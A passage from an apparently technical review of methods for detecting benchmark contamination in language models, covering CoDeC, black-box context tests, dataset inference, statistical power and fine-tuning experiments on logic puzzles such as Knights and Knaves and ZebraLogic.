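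The guarantee holds only if the original order is arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the datasets flagged in *MEGAVERSE*, has several questions about each paragraph. Text is more predictable to any model when related questions are adjacent, so the tester has to shuffle whole groups. FOLIO also has to be shuffled in groups, because a story's premises repeat with each of its conclusions. A list of ZebraLogic puzzles sorted by size would also break the assumption. The test will miss copies whose order has changed, for example because a developer mixed the problems with other fine-tuning data.

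### Whether other problems help

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a test by Zawalski and colleagues, relies on the fact that examples usually improve a model's predictions. After reading one GSM8K problem, a model that has never seen the dataset will predict the next one more easily, because the first problem shows the style and format. A model trained on GSM8K has already learned these, so the extra problem helps little and may even interfere with what the model has memorized.

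The test has four steps:

1. Record the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a problem x.
2. Put another problem from the same dataset in front of x and measure again, counting only the tokens of x.
3. Subtract the first number from the second. The difference, Δ(x), is negative if the extra problem made x harder to predict.
4. Repeat for the whole dataset. The contamination score is the share of problems for which Δ(x) is below zero.

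Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 open models, comparing data from each model's training set with data published later. They measured how well it separated the two using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. CoDeC reached 0.999, while three older measures based on the probability of the text reached between 0.76 and 0.90.

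They treat a score above 80% as a red flag and a score below 60% as no evidence of contamination. Unseen datasets usually score under 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%, so they advise comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

A high CoDeC score doesn't show that the benchmark's own problems were in the training data. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. They regard this as an advantage, since training on very similar data can inflate benchmark results too. But for logic datasets, this means CoDeC can't distinguish contamination from familiarity with the task. A model trained on a million newly generated ProofWriter-style questions might get the same CoDeC score as one trained on the benchmark itself.

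CoDeC also has trouble with the kind of model that companies now sell. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning had left it bad at continuing a text. The largest models tended to score very low. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that these models rely less on memorization, but a test that gives all large models low scores would do little to tell them apart.

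### A context test that uses only returned text

Most companies now show few or none of their models' token probabilities. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to black-box access. They give the model the true beginning of a document and check whether the next token it writes is correct. They then repeat the test with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed before that beginning.

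At most positions, the extra text makes no difference. Where it does, it either helps (a wrong token becomes right) or hurts (a right token becomes wrong). The score is the share of changes that hurt:

S = hurt / (helped + hurt).

In one example, a small open model read two patent texts. For the text in its training data, the context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, which gives a score of 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, the context helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, which gives a score of 0.09.

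Only about one position in ten changes, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues select tokens that complete a phrase also found in the context, starting with the longest matching phrases. They check up to 16 tokens per document, each with two queries, so an audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

On 11 open base models (models without later training for chat), the new test had a mean dataset-level AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.732 for a completion test, 0.674 and 0.562 for two other text-only methods, and 0.961 for CoDeC, which has access to probabilities. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the new test flagged 116 of 129 seen datasets and 9 of 179 unseen ones. Its AUC for single documents was only 0.780, so it is much more informative about a dataset than about any one problem in it.

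These figures are less reliable because the unseen datasets are newer than the seen ones and differ from them in other ways. Lau and colleagues found that a simple classifier could partly tell the two groups apart from the texts alone, without a language model, with an AUC of 0.718. They therefore fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 datasets, so that exposure no longer depended on the kind of text. The detection method's AUC fell to 0.858, still well above chance.

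In a smaller but more convincing experiment, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned one model on GSM8K, on the programming set MBPP, on both or on neither. Each dataset scored between 0.53 and 0.64 when the model had trained on it and below 0.08 when it had not, and this held for both math and programming. However, the model went through the data four times, which is much more exposure than a benchmark would normally get in pretraining.

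### The audits of commercial models

Lau and colleagues then audited five commercial models: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only the two Claude models are closed, since Moonshot and DeepSeek offer their models' weights for download. The audits cost at most $133 in total.

The test needs a model that continues a text, but a commercial model normally replies to it. Lau and colleagues therefore used services that let them write the start of the model's reply. With this method, open models produced the correct next token at 73% of positions, compared with under 2% when they sent the same text as an ordinary user message.

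The test failed on the Claude models. Without context, about 93% of the replies were in an assistant's voice, and the correct token appeared at only 0.5% of positions for Opus and 1.2% for Sonnet. The scores mostly measured when the model stopped acting as an assistant. Opus scored 1.00, the maximum, on a set of competition mathematics problems, but that score came from three changes in a single document. Lau and colleagues don't treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

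The other three models continued the text, but the results were still unclear. Wikipedia text, which they had very probably seen, scored 0.49 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3. Reddit posts from 2026, which Lau and colleagues used as a control, scored 0.46 and 0.48 respectively. MMLU scored at or below the controls for every model.

Lau and colleagues call these audits exploratory for several reasons. Outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't check the results. The controls were small, with only 25 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, and the newest models may have seen some of them. Kimi's service also didn't allow the setting that makes replies nearly repeatable. The most serious problem is that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text very well. The context then has few wrong tokens to correct, so the score depends on a handful of changes.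 This problem will get worse as models improve. Some providers have also already stopped letting users write the start of a reply on newer models.

The most accurate of these text-only tests has not yet produced a usable result on a closed model. Lau and colleagues also didn't audit any of the seven logic datasets.

### Short problems built from templates

Logic problems would be difficult to test for memorization even with full access to the model's probabilities. In the Mia problem, other words besides "music" are predictable. After the first two premises and "Mia is a", the natural next word is "violinist", because the chain of inference needs a starting point. "Mia is bored" is then one of the few conclusions worth asking about. Only "Mia", "bored" and the first mention of "violinist" are hard to guess, so a model could get most of the other words right without having memorized the problem.

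FOLIO's language is more varied, but a model that completes a premise about a real person or place may have learned the fact from Wikipedia rather than from the dataset. Short problems are also hard to test, because CoDeC and the test by Lau and colleagues both skip the first ten tokens of every text, which would remove a large part of a problem as short as Mia's.

Template wording makes the completion test and the quiz overstate contamination, and makes context tests understate it. One ProofWriter question shows the model the sentence patterns of all the others, so including it as context helps the model predict them whether or not it has seen them before. In an extreme case, Zawalski and colleagues tested a dataset made of one text repeated with small random changes. It scored 0 on all four models, even when the text came from the training data. Real logic datasets are more varied, but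 the same effect should lower their scores.

This matters for the one audit of ProofWriter in this literature that reports figures for several models. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, ran CoDeC on five small open models before using the dataset in their own experiments:

| Model | ProofWriter | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
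| Qwen3-4B | 0.3% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-3B | 31.1% | 78.1% | 0.0% |

By the absolute thresholds, none of the ProofWriter scores indicates contamination. But Falcon3-3B is a clear outlier, which Zawalski and colleagues also consider a warning sign. The model may have trained on ProofWriter or on similar questions.

The last column is a reason to interpret the zeros cautiously. GSM8K+ is Senatorov and colleagues' variant of GSM8K. It keeps the original word problems but gives new meanings to plus, minus, times and divide, and states them in each prompt. Falcon3-3B's result fell from 78.1% on GSM8K to 0.0% on GSM8K+, although the model had presumably seen the word problems in both equally often. The text shared by all the GSM8K+ prompts most likely helped prediction so much that it hid any sign of memorization.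 ProofWriter's repeated sentence patterns could have the same effect.

Lau and colleagues' method of choosing tokens would also work badly here. It favors tokens in phrases that recur across the dataset, such as "is a", and tends to skip names like "Mia", which are the tokens that would reveal memorization.

One advantage of generated datasets is that their randomness is known. Suppose a program picks the name in each problem at random from 20 names, and the tester asks the model to supply the name at its first mention. A model that has not seen the dataset will be right 5% of the time on average, whichever names it favors. The chance of it getting at least 15 out of 100 right by luck is about 1 in 7,000. Such a test would need only the model's text output, but it would miss a model that had learned the answers without the names.

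### How often the tests are right

The original papers mostly tried these methods under favorable conditions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three gray-box methods to 25 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they knew from the developers' documentation which data the models had trained on. Of 335 outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct. Adding up their results by method gives:

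| Method | Correct outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference, with a real reference set | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Dataset inference, with an artificial reference set | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

Inconclusive CoDeC scores count as not correct. The study didn't include the completion, quiz, hidden-option or order tests, so the 60% doesn't measure how reliable they are.

Dataset inference combines many weak signs of memorization, such as unusually high probabilities, and tests whether they are stronger in the suspect dataset than in a reference set that the model was not trained on. The two sets must otherwise be alike. When Zarzecki and colleagues used random samples from the same source, the method was right in 28 of 32 cases. When they compared the training and test splits of real benchmarks, it was right in 12 of 18 cases, fewer than the 15 that always answering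 "not trained" would have gotten right. It wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 had been trained on MMLU and on DROP, a reading benchmark, probably because the splits differ in difficulty or style.

One version of the test trains a small model to write an artificial reference set. A benchmark is too small for this training, and the artificial texts were so easy to tell from real ones that the difference hid any sign of memorization.

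CoDeC had an AUC of 0.999 when Zawalski and colleagues used it to separate one dataset from another, but its 49% comes from a test in which Zarzecki and colleagues used it to separate the training and test splits of the same dataset, and it gave both splits similar scores. Evaluators usually need to distinguish between splits, because a model that has seen FOLIO's training stories but not its validation stories has a much weaker advantage than one that has seen both. CoDeC would have trouble telling these two models apart.

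Dataset inference looks more promising for generated logic datasets than for most benchmarks. Anyone can run the public program for PrOntoQA or Knights and Knaves to produce a reference set that matches the original and that no model has seen. The method worked best with this kind of reference set. It still requires word probabilities, and Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts for the final comparison. ProofWriter is large enough for this, but ZebraLogic has only 1,000 puzzles in total and FOLIO's validation set has 204 problems. FOLIO also has no program that could generate more stories like the ones its annotators wrote from scratch.

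Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can also weaken the signals these tests use. A negative result may therefore mean that the model never saw the problems, or that it did see them but the test could not detect this. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), testers can distinguish these cases, and so interpret a negative result, only if they know how much contamination the test would have detected.

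## How much contamination a test can detect

How much a negative result means depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects contamination of a given size when it is there. Suppose one of these methods finds no sign that a model has seen FOLIO's 204 validation problems. That is reassuring if the method would have caught a model that had seen 5% of them, but it means very little if the method would have missed a model that had seen half.

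Low power explains some of the failures in the previous section. One method that Zarzecki and colleagues tried was right in 12 of 32 cases when it had only as much text to learn from as a benchmark contains, and in 23 of 32 when it had far more. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma work out how power depends on the exposed fraction α and the size of the benchmark.

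### A mixture of seen and unseen problems

A test gives each problem a score, such as how closely the model's continuation matches the original wording on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores of unseen problems follow one distribution, P0, and those of seen problems another, P1. If the model saw a fraction α of the benchmark, the scores follow the mixture

Qα = (1 − α)P0 + αP1.

A clean benchmark produces only P0, so the tester has to distinguish the mixture from P0. This is easier if the exposed fraction α is large, if scores on seen and unseen problems differ greatly, or if there are many problems. The test's sensitivity grows only with the square root of the number of problems, m, so if α halves, the tester needs four times as many problems.

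Shihab and colleagues measure the difference between seen and unseen problems by the test's efficacy,

e = |average score of seen problems − average score of unseen problems| / standard deviation of unseen scores.

If scores average 40 on unseen problems, with a standard deviation of 20, and 50 on seen problems, then exposure raises scores by e = 0.5 standard deviations. When a fraction α of the problems has been seen, the benchmark's average score rises by 10α points. The standard error of an average of 204 scores is 20/√204, or 1.4 points. In general, exposure shifts the average of m scores by αe√m standard errors.

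To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester raises an alarm only when the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the clean value. To have 80% power, the expected shift must exceed that threshold by about another 0.841. The smallest fraction that the test can reliably detect is therefore

α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

With e = 0.5, this gives 2.486 / (0.5 × 14.28) = 0.35 for FOLIO, so the model must have seen about 71 of the 204 problems for the test to detect contamination. For ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles, the required share is about 16%.

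| Efficacy e | Knights and Knaves, one group size (100) | FOLIO validation set (204) | ZebraLogic (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 70% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 16% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 8% |

The smallest detectable fractions in the FOLIO column are too low, because the formula assumes independent problems and FOLIO's 204 problems come from only about 68 stories. Shihab and colleagues count problems from the same source as one. Doing the same for FOLIO gives m = 68, and with e = 0.5 the smallest detectable fraction is then 60%.

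A cleverer test can help only up to a point. Shihab and colleagues define a second quantity, ρ, which measures how different P0 and P1 are in everything the tester observes. No score's efficacy can exceed it. They prove that for any test whatsoever, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least

1 − ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

Here ρ measures how strongly exposure to a problem affects what the tester can observe. If ρ is 0.5 and a model saw 10% of 204 independent problems, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the contamination at most about 46% of the time. If exposure has no observable effect, ρ is zero and no number of problems is enough to detect it.

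### What efficacy to expect

Shihab and colleagues measured the signal's strength by training a small open model, Pythia-160M, on data that included four copies each of questions from the reading benchmark SQuAD. For comparison, they ran a matching training session without the questions. Exact copies raised the exposed questions' scores by 1.01 standard deviations relative to held-out questions, and paraphrases raised them by 0.70. Training on only the answers or explanations made no detectable difference.

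This last result suggests that tests that look for familiar wording may barely detect a leaked list of answers to a logic dataset, even though Sainz and colleagues consider leaked labels the most harmful form of contamination. Shihab and colleagues used the model's word probabilities in all of their tests and ran no black-box tests. A tester who sees only the returned text would probably get a weaker signal.

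### Where the formula fails

The planning formula is an approximation, and it overestimated power when tested. Shihab and colleagues further trained small open models on half of a collection of texts, then used the formula to choose how many texts to test to detect 20% exposure. In the nine cases where the two halves passed checks for similarity, the formula predicted 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. In the eight cases where they could estimate the number of texts needed, the formula's figure was typically about 59% of that number.

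The formula gave sample sizes of only 14 to 72 texts in these cases, and Shihab and colleagues suspect that the approximation is inaccurate at such small numbers. It may be more accurate for a set the size of FOLIO or ZebraLogic. In the SQuAD experiment, where it gave sample sizes of 208 to 371 questions, it was within a factor of two. If the same shortfall applied to larger sets, the thresholds for e = 0.5 would rise from 35% to about 45% for FOLIO and from 16% to about 20% for ZebraLogic.

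The formula also assumes that the tester knows the average score on unseen problems exactly. If the tester instead estimates it from 204 unseen problems, the effective m for FOLIO drops from 204 to 102, and the threshold rises to 49%.

A better way to plan a test is to simulate it. Shihab and colleagues drew repeated samples from their control data, ran the real test on each, and increased the sample size until the power was high enough. This gave 79% to 92% power in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the procedure produced no sample size, while the formula gave 22 texts, which achieved 1% power.

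They also derived a guaranteed lower bound on α that should exceed the true value at most 5% of the time. It subtracts a generous allowance for chance from the observed difference between the benchmark and the unseen controls. With 512 items, the bound was zero in every case, however many the model had seen. Establishing an exposure of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. Even if a model had seen all of FOLIO's validation set and the signal was as strong as the best one they measured, the bound would typically be only about 31%.

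### Controls for a closed model

To measure e, a tester needs problems the model has certainly seen and problems it certainly hasn't, with no other systematic difference between them. An outsider testing a closed model rarely has both. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders can't establish how the model would have behaved without the suspect data, because they don't know the training set and retraining a large model costs too much. Text newer than the model is certainly unseen, but it differs in other ways, as in Lau and colleagues' tests.

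The programs behind generated logic datasets can produce new puzzles for the unseen group, but they cannot provide puzzles that the model is certain to have seen. FOLIO's test set was not public when *LINC* (2023) used the dataset, so FOLIO's owners could use it as the unseen group. Zhang and colleagues object to such comparisons because publishing a text changes what other people write. A model may therefore find the public stories easier because it has read texts influenced by them.

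Older models are also of little help as a clean baseline. Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked at 12 models and 11 benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. For nine benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the problems. In a larger set of 69 models, the few clean ones were so much weaker that the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on the averaging method.

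A test that asks the model for randomly chosen names needs no controls to determine its false-alarm rate, and Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule behind this. But the rule doesn't give the test's power, so a tester who finds no contamination still has to assume a value of e. The tester should therefore report α_min for several values of e, as in the table above.

### What an unknown α does to a score

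Because tests leave α uncertain, they also leave the model's accuracy on unseen problems uncertain. The worst case is that the model solves every exposed problem. The formula for a contaminated score then becomes A = α + (1 − α)p, where p is accuracy on unseen problems, so

p = (A − α) / (1 − α).

Suppose a model scores 85% on a benchmark, α is the share of problems it was exposed to in training, and p is its accuracy on the rest. If it answers every exposed problem correctly, its error rate on unseen problems is the observed error rate divided by 1 − α, so p is 85% if α is zero, about 79% if α is 0.3, and 70% if α is 0.5. If exposure made no difference, p is 85% whatever α is. As long as exposure never makes the model worse, p lies between these two values. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995.

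A negative test on FOLIO with e = 0.5 is still consistent with an α of up to about 35%. If the observed score is 85%, the score on unseen problems, p, could then be anywhere from 77% to 85%. If the 68 stories are the right unit to count, α could be as high as 60% and p as low as 62%.

FOLIO's validation set has 22 problems with known errors. *LINC* lists eight of these, about 4% of the set, in which the published label contradicts the published formulas. A model that gives the published label on most of the eight may have memorized the labels, but it may also have worked them out from the English text, which might support a label where the formulas don't.

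### Sampling error

The standard error of a score is √(A(1 − A)/m), which is 2.5 points for a score of 85% on 204 problems. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points either way. With that margin and an α between 0 and 35%, accuracy on unseen problems could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 90%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this standard margin is too narrow for small sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right, as four models did on 200 PrOntoQA questions, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate. It gives a range of 98.1% to 100% for those models, and 79% to 89% for a score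 of 85% on FOLIO.

Related problems widen the margin again. According to the standard formula that Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested on real benchmark results, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (V − 1)r,

where V is the number of problems per source and r is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. (Qiu writes ρ for r.) The correlation was about 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Nobody seems to have published a value for FOLIO. With three conclusions per story, these two extremes would give margins of about 8 and 5 points. FOLIO probably falls somewhere between them, since conclusions about one story share all their premises but often need different proofs.

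### Comparing versions problem by problem

Evaluators often look for contamination by changing the problems and comparing the model's scores on the original and changed versions. Suppose a model solves 173 of the 204 original FOLIO problems and 159 of the changed ones, a gap of 6.9 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the gap is 7.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

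But most of the chance variation comes from some problems being harder than others, and this largely cancels out when the evaluator compares each problem with its own changed version. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models. Suppose the model solved 18 problems only in the original version and 4 only in the changed version. The margin of error then falls to 4.4 points, which is smaller than the gap between the two scores.

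The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains for comparing two methods. The test uses only the 22 problems where the two versions had different outcomes. If the change made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would happen about 0.4% of the time. The same two totals could also come from 34 losses and 20 gains, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an evaluator publishes only the two percentages.

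Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so it helps to ask each version several times and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the smallest statistically significant difference between two models on 164 programming problems at 50% accuracy. It is about 11 points for independent scores, 8 for paired scores, and 2 to 4 for paired scores averaged over many answers.

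Paired comparisons still have limited power on small datasets. Xiao and Cheng calculated that they could detect gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 points between original and paraphrased problems with 80% power, using 659 to 1,032 problems per benchmark. Scaling their figures to 204 problems gives detectable gaps of roughly 8 to 11 points. For a model that scores 85% on the originals, an 8-point gap would require about 35% of the problems to have been exposed, even if the model had memorized every exposed answer and paraphrasing removed all of that advantage.

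Pairing also can't correct for changes that make the problems harder. When Xiao and Cheng compared original and paraphrased versions of HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice sentence endings, the models they used as a clean baseline scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version. They therefore subtract the clean model's drop from the tested model's drop. For a closed model, this requires finding a clean model that the rewording affects in the same way.

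Evaluators who test many models should expect some gaps to appear by chance. With 12 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. *MathConstruct* (2025), which introduces a set of competition mathematics problems, compared 12 models on original and rephrased wordings. It reports that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the original wording, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. That gap would be significant if o1-mini were the only model tested, but it was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

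## Training models on logic puzzles to measure the effect of exposure

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by contaminating a model themselves. They train it on some puzzles, hold back others from the same source, and test it on both. Because they know which puzzles the model saw, they can measure its accuracy on seen puzzles (m in the formula for a contaminated score) and on unseen ones (p). If they assign the puzzles at random, differences in age or style can't explain a gap between the two scores. They can also test the model before training it on the puzzles, which an outsider can't do with a finished model that may have learned the benchmark.

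This works even with some closed models, because companies let customers fine-tune them. The customer still doesn't know what data the model was trained on before, but can measure what the added training changed. Such experiments show how a known amount of exposure affects a score, but not how much exposure a commercial model has had.

### Knights and Knaves as a satisfiability problem

Xie and colleagues used Knights and Knaves because a program can generate, solve and alter the puzzles. Let Bᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. Only knights tell the truth, so Bᵢ and Sᵢ must be both true or both false. A solution therefore makes this formula true, where ⇔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and":

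(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ ... ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N).

Finding values that make such a formula true is the Boolean satisfiability problem. In the earlier example, Ava says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. There are four combinations to check:

| Ava | Ben | Does Ava's statement fit her role? | Does Ben's statement fit his role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | No | Yes |
| Knight | Knave | Yes | Yes |
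| Knave | Knight | Yes | No |
| Knave | Knave | No | Yes |

The generator gives each person a random statement, which can be built from simpler claims using "and", "or", "not", "if ... then" and "if and only if". A solver then tries every combination of roles (256 for eight people), and the program keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works. Another component writes a step-by-step solution by assuming a role for one person at a time and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction.

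The program can also make six kinds of small change to a puzzle:

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New statement | One person says something else entirely | Different |
| New elementary claim | "Ben is a knave" becomes "Ben is a knight" inside a longer statement | Different |
| Uncommon names | Ava becomes Zephyr | Same roles |
| Other role names | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Same roles, renamed |
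| New order | Ben's statement comes before Ava's | Same |
| Swapped roles | Knights lie and knaves tell the truth | Knight and knave trade places |

For example, if Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Ava becomes the knave and Ben the knight. For the two logical changes, the program searches for a puzzle with exactly one solution, which must differ from the original solution. No change to a single elementary claim works for Ava and Ben's puzzle, and the program found no valid change of this kind for 24% of the two-person training puzzles. It always found one for puzzles with seven or eight people.

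### The memorization score

Xie and colleagues define a memorization score as

(puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after a small change) / all puzzles.

If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 80 after the change, its score is (80 − 50)/100 = 0.30. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score doesn't by itself indicate reasoning and has to be read together with accuracy.

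A high memorization score doesn't always indicate memorization either. Suppose a model has never seen any of the puzzles and has a 60% chance of solving each version, independently of the other. It will solve the original and fail the changed version 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time, so its score will be about 0.24. If the two versions are equally hard and the chances are independent, unreliability alone can produce a score of up to 0.25. It is therefore safest to compare the scores on training puzzles with those on unseen ones, which Xie and colleagues also report.

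Selecting puzzles by whether the model solved them can mislead in other ways. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model trained on leaked mathematics problems. On the 25 leaked problems that the model newly solved, its accuracy on fresh versions rose by 40 percentage points. On the 12 newly solved problems that had not leaked, it rose by 25 points, so most of the apparent effect came from selecting problems on which the model had improved.

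After a logical change, the memorized answer is always wrong, but if only the names change, a model that recognizes the puzzle can give the memorized roles and still be right. A low score under changes of wording therefore can't rule out memorized answers.

### Half of the hardest training puzzles

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two small models from 2024, now several generations old. They used Meta's open Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained a separate copy for each puzzle size, defined by the number of people in the puzzle, on 1,000 puzzles (200 for two people), and kept the 100 test puzzles for each size out of training. They trained some copies on only questions and answers, and others on the worked solutions as well. Training made 50 passes through the puzzles for Llama and 5 for GPT-4o mini. To save money, they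 measured GPT-4o mini's training accuracy on only 100 puzzles per size.

GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its three- and five-person training puzzles. On eight-person training puzzles, memorization scores reached about 0.50, meaning that the models solved only the original version of about half the puzzles. Under the assumptions above, unreliability alone could produce at most half that score. Memorization scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, especially for larger groups, and were usually lower for GPT-4o mini than for Llama.

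Changing a puzzle's logic produced higher memorization scores than most changes to its wording. Xie and colleagues infer that the models could understand the same puzzle in different words. They may be right, but models that had memorized the answers would show the same pattern, because the answer stays the same when only the wording changes.

Swapping the roles was an exception. The models got almost none of these puzzles right, and Llama's memorization score reached about 0.80. Xie and colleagues, who treat this change mainly as a reference, suspect that the models kept assuming that knights are truthful, whatever the puzzle said. If so, the score reflects the models' association of "knight" with honesty more than their memory of particular puzzles.

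### Better at unseen puzzles too

As the models memorized more training puzzles, they also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually raised accuracy on puzzles with fewer or more people. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions. Its accuracy on unseen eight-person puzzles rose from about 1% (guessing would give 0.4%) to 52%, an improvement that memorized answers to other puzzles can't explain.

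The memorization score can rise even while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 training puzzles but fails 24 of those 40 after a change. Later it solves 90 and fails 45 of those 90 after a change. Its memorization score rises from 0.24 to 0.45, but the number of puzzles it solves in both versions also rises, from 16 to 45. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern during training. As the memorization score rose, the models failed a smaller share of their solved puzzles after a change.

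It is less clear what the models learned. In one experiment, Llama improved on unseen puzzles although every answer in its training data was wrong. Xie and colleagues made each wrong answer by reversing the roles of at least one person, with the number of people chosen at random. They suggest that Llama learned from the roles that remained correct. However, if every number was equally likely, more than half of the roles were wrong on average (60% in five-person puzzles), so Llama may partly have learned how to present an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the answers to its five-person puzzles were wrong, and it got worse at easier ones, but it improved when at most half of the answers were wrong.

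Xie and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones using the fine-tuned Llama's internal activity. It was almost perfect at some layers, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they scored the classifier on the same 400 statements they had fitted it to. Accuracy was lower with the original Llama, usually below 90%, so fine-tuning did change the model's internal activity.

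A classifier using the text of the puzzles, the worked solutions and the model's answers predicted which puzzles a model had memorized with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. An evaluator therefore can't reliably identify the memorized puzzles, delete them and trust the score on the rest.

### Later training on the same puzzles

A different team (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead in *Logic-RL*, rewarding correct answers in the right format. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on eight-person puzzles, a size it had not trained on, rose from 1% to 67%. Its scores on two sets of mathematics contests also rose, by 125% and 38% of their starting values, so the benefit extended beyond this type of puzzle.

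The same team reused the memorization score to compare training methods. Fine-tuning on filtered answers raised the score quickly but barely improved accuracy on unseen puzzles. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on unseen puzzles with little or no rise in the score. This result is consistent with the limited effect of the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The effect of a leak may therefore depend on the training stage.

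Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same model and type of puzzle. *Logic-RL* reports a score of 20% for OpenAI's o1 on eight-person puzzles, compared with 86% in the earlier study by Xie and colleagues. Differences in the test setup or the version of the model must explain part of a gap this large.

The puzzles are now commonly used to train models. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model on 1,000 examples from the official generator and then training it on 5,000 more problems. A closed model may have had similar training.

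### Exact and semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic and MuSR

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates have the same effect as exact ones. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training. To make semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles, they paraphrased the text, shuffled the clues, or replaced whole categories, such as colors with shapes. For MuSR's murder mysteries, they wrote new stories from the same tree of facts, sometimes after changing facts that didn't affect the answer.

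They also tested each model on a related control benchmark. These are the accuracies in the latest version of the paper, in percent:

| Benchmark and training text | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, before training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
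| **ZebraLogic**, before training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| Shuffled, with new categories | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| **MBPP** (programming), before training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

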